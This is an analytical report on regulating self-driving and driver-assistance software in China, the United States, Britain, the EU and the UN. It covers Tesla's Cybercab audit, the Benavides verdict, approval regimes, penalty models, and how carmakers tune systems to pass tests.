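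These measures have changed the language companies use to describe their software. Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" on its website, and in September 2025 it recalled about 117,000 SU7s to improve their motorway driving with an update. The features kept spreading, and by July 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance and more than 30% could follow a navigation route. The ministry's limits applied to advertising and updates, not to how many cars had the features, so this growth doesn't show that the limits failed.

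City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash that gives some reason for doubt. In October 2025, six months after the ministry's meeting, a Changan car with driver assistance engaged hit a broken-down lorry, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators blamed distraction and too much trust in the system. Stricter advertising had therefore not reached every driver, although one crash can't establish a trend.

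According to the same article, carmakers have in recent years made a habit of adding features month by month through updates. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told City News Service that the new standards would end this, because any update that affects automated control will need safety validation, including road tests. If he is right that the standards are necessary, the April 2025 instructions probably did not end the practice. A count of driver-assistance updates before and after that meeting, including how many later needed correction, would be better evidence, but none appears to be public.

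### The American system and the Cybercab

In the United States, NHTSA writes the federal safety standards and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* contrasts this with most other countries, where a new model typically needs clearance before launch. NHTSA checks afterwards, and can audit a certification, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall.

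The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none limits how often driving software may fail. They were written for cars with a human driver, which creates difficulties for cars without manual controls. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that software could count as the driver under some standards, but that the brakes still had to have a foot control. The agency has since studied how 81 standards apply to new vehicle designs, according to its *Technical Translation Research* (2025). Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency began work on eight changes in the past year, including to the rules on brake pedals and mirrors. The existing standards apply until it finishes those changes.

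Tesla's Cybercab is the first large test of this arrangement. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla certified that it met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles on launch day, 3 September 2026. The audit will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car.

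Although the Cybercab faces an NHTSA audit, the agency has not announced a recall or determined that the car breaks any standard, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*. Tesla says it engineered the Cybercab "to be the safest car on the road". Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told IBTimes Australia that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the car could comply.

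Zoox took a slower route with a similar vehicle. NHTSA began examining Zoox's own certification in March 2023 and closed the inquiry in August 2025, after the company met a list of requests. Zoox also asked for an exemption from some standards and received one for commercial service in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). This kind of exemption is temporary and limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year.

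Tesla avoided both the wait and the limit. If the Cybercab audit takes as long as the Zoox inquiry, it will end in early 2029, and Tesla can keep expanding until then unless NHTSA acts sooner. Koopman said in the IBTimes Australia article that a dispute over a "creative interpretation" of the rules could take regulators years to resolve. If Tesla's certification stands, other companies will learn that asking for permission only delayed Zoox. The audit did hurt Tesla, whose shares were down 6.5% by noon the next day, but share prices can recover long before an audit ends.

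The audit will also show very little about how reliably the Cybercab drives, because a car could meet every federal equipment standard and still run red lights. NHTSA has to address bad driving through its power over safety defects, as it did with Waymo and the school buses, and it usually needs incidents on the road before it can show that a defect exists.

### Liability after the Benavides verdict

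Courts can also make a hasty release more expensive. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with the older Autopilot system switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

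In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a pedestrian's death in a crash involving a Model S. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The verdict showed that other makers of driver-assistance systems might be liable even when a human is supervising.

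Tesla has appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. It argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The Benavides estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court applied that cap to Tesla's share, the total would fall to about $172 million.

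Even if the full award survives, the delay weakens it as a deterrent. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict. If Tesla pays eight years after the crash, and a manager discounts future payments at 10% a year, the $243 million was worth about $113 million on the day of the crash. Companies can also misjudge the risk. Court filings show that a few months before the verdict, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

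A company could also reduce its legal risk after the verdict by advertising its system more modestly or by checking more strictly that the driver is watching. Both would probably prevent crashes, but neither would make the software fail less often. The incentive to make the software more reliable should be stronger for driverless cars, because there is no driver to take two-thirds of the blame. Politicians could weaken that incentive, however. A bill in Florida's senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

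### Approval before use

Britain, the European Union and the United Nations have written rules that require someone other than the maker to agree that an automated car is safe before customers use it. China's standard for Levels 3 and 4 is similar to the UN's rules.

| | Safety standard | Evidence | Software updates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Proof that the car can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it | A named company must keep the car up to standard after changes | Law passed; full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
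| EU rule of 2022 | No unreasonable safety risk | The maker's documents, audits and tests | Changes that affect the approval need a new decision | In force; amended in March 2026 |
| UN regulation | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver; no unreasonable risk | Audit of safety management, a safety case, and simulated, track and road tests | Makers manage changes; thresholds still under discussion | Countries can object until 30 January 2027 |
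| China, Levels 3 and 4 | At least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver | Assessment of the maker, a safety case and confirmatory tests | Validation, including road tests, according to Cui | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

A careful and competent driver, like the attentive driver in Waymo's tests, is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but none of the four rules turns it into a required crash rate. Draft UN guidance would let makers explain how they apply the benchmark, and no method would count as better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. One maker could compare its car with a simulated attentive driver and another with the crash records of sober drivers, and both could meet the standard with cars of quite different reliability.

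The European Union comes closest to setting a numerical safety target. It requires makers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks, and a note in its 2022 rule gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death every 300 million miles, or about 30% of the American death rate in 2025. By the rule of three, a maker would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show that its system meets the target, which would take Waymo's present fleet four and a half years. No company could do that before approval, so assessors have to judge the maker's analysis and simulations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rule, which remains in force.

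The UN rules also rely on judgement. They depend more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a report of a March 2026 session reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that makers who use simulation as evidence must validate the simulation. An authority following these rules would examine much the same material as Waymo's Safety Board, but from outside the company.

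The UN forum adopted identical rules under two treaties in June 2026. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The rules take effect under that agreement unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026), so 13 objections would block them. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Each is expected to start bringing the rules into its own law, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can decline if it explains why in writing. The American vote in favour therefore does not end self-certification.

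Britain's act also makes it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or to withhold it, and the manager the company has named as responsible for that information may be guilty too. In the Cruise case, American prosecutors obtained an admission from the company, but they had to rely on a general law against false records. In June 2025 the British government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, ahead of the full system.

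Software updates remain the hardest part of approval. Existing UN rules require a maker to have a system for managing them. In Britain, Vehicle Certification Agency assessors audit that system and interview the people involved, according to the agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The maker then decides whether each update affects anything the approval covers, and returns to the authority if it does. But nobody can trace all the effects of retraining a neural network, so a maker could honestly decide that an update needs no new approval and be wrong. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group has listed updates and their thresholds for further work.

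Approval is also only as strict as its rules. Since September 2024, carmakers have been able to get driver assistance approved under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). In January 2026, delegates endorsed wider rules that permit features the regulation had restricted. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, called the resulting technology "risky" in its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

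### Which tools change the payoff of a hasty release?

In the earlier example of two developers, both would choose reliability work over expansion only if a crash cost the responsible developer more than $400 million. The figure was so high because a hasty expansion had only a 10% chance of causing a crash.

A regulator that checks releases beforehand can deter unready ones with a much smaller penalty if it catches them more often than crashes expose them. Suppose both developers need approval to expand, and the regulator rejects each unready release with a fixed probability but never rejects a ready one. A rejected developer gains nothing from its expansion and loses money through delay, repeated tests and bad publicity. The table shows how much a rejection would have to cost for both developers to do reliability work, whatever each expected the other to do.

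| Chance that the regulator rejects an unready release | Cost of a rejection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $171 million |
| 25% | $53 million |
| 50% | $15 million |
| 90% | $1 million |

A few months of delay could plausibly cost a robotaxi company $15 million, so a regulator that caught half of all unready releases might not need fines, while one that caught a tenth would change very little. The skill of the assessors therefore matters more than the size of the penalties, and regulators will have to compete with developers to hire people who understand the software. Requiring approval also helps when developers don't trust each other, because each knows that its rival must pass the same checks.

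China's limits on advertising instead reduce what a developer gains from a new feature. Both developers in the example chose reliability work once releasing a feature first was worth less. But a customer on a test drive can still see that a car changes lanes by itself, so the limits probably remove only part of the gain.

Recalls give companies much less reason to invest in reliability when the remedy is an update. Waymo and Xiaomi paid mainly for engineering they would have needed anyway, and they kept the revenue they had earned before the recall. A suspension costs far more because the company loses the use of the feature or the whole service. California could bar Waymo from its motorways within days of the November incidents because driverless companies need the state's permission to operate. These permits are the nearest thing to approval in the United States, although a company can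 choose to launch in a state with looser rules.

Companies that the approval process misses can still face liability, including those whose updates turn out worse than anyone expected. Liability would deter companies more if cases ended sooner. For now, it may mainly affect insurers and investors, who can make a developer pay for risk before any crash happens.

### Does approval delay safer cars?

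While a safer car waits for approval, people continue to travel with human drivers who crash more often. Delaying one city's service for a quarter would cause very few additional deaths, but delaying the whole industry could cause thousands (see the section on competition). A national approval rule could cause an industry-wide delay if every developer had to wait for it. However, the estimate of thousands assumes that the cars keep improving after launch, and competition may discourage that unless some rule rewards reliability.

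Approval can also save time. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers fear differing national rules would keep a car developed for one market out of others. A maker with one approval under the 1958 agreement could enter dozens of countries without repeating its tests. Self-certification is faster for the first launch in the United States, but it gives the maker no approval to show a regulator in Germany or Japan.

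Delay is a more serious problem for updates. If a developer finishes a release every six weeks and each review takes twelve, its cars will always run software that is two releases old, and corrections will be delayed along with new features. Regulators could reduce the harm by letting developers restrict or switch off a feature immediately, as Waymo did with motorways in May 2026, and reviewing the replacement afterwards. They could also review small corrections faster than new features, although this would require deciding which corrections count as small.

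The same argument has arisen over liability. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the Benavides verdict could stifle new products. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the reply from an association of lawyers who represent injured people, which said that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products. Each group is defending its members' income, but Dawid and Muehlheusser's model partly supports both, because greater liability in the model led to safer cars but later launches. The new approval standards could help courts apply the negligence rule that did better in the model, by showing what a careful developer would have done.

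### Working to the test

A developer that has to pass a test may improve its performance on the test and nothing else. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute repeated the crash on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

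China's standard may be more exposed to this than the UN rules because it includes a uniform set of test scenarios. Eighteen vehicle manufacturers, including BYD and Xiaomi, also helped draft it. These companies know best where their systems fail, but they have an interest in tests they can pass.

Regulators can make such tests harder to exploit by keeping most of the scenarios secret and drawing new ones each time. Suppose a company has tuned its car to pass every published scenario, but the car fails 2% of those in a large secret collection. If assessors draw 50 at random and allow no failures, the car has a 36% chance of passing. If they draw 200, the chance falls to about 2%. A secret collection still contains only situations its designers have thought of, and finding the remaining faults in a very reliable car takes far more scenarios.

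The UN approach asks for a safety case, which gives developers no fixed target to design for, but they can still tailor the safety case to its reviewers. A developer may learn which arguments assessors accept and produce a well-written document for a car that has not improved. Monitoring on the road is the best protection against both problems, since a developer can't rehearse for ordinary traffic. Monitoring works only if the authority sees the mileage and failures of each release separately, and can stop a release whose record is worse than the developer predicted in its safety case.
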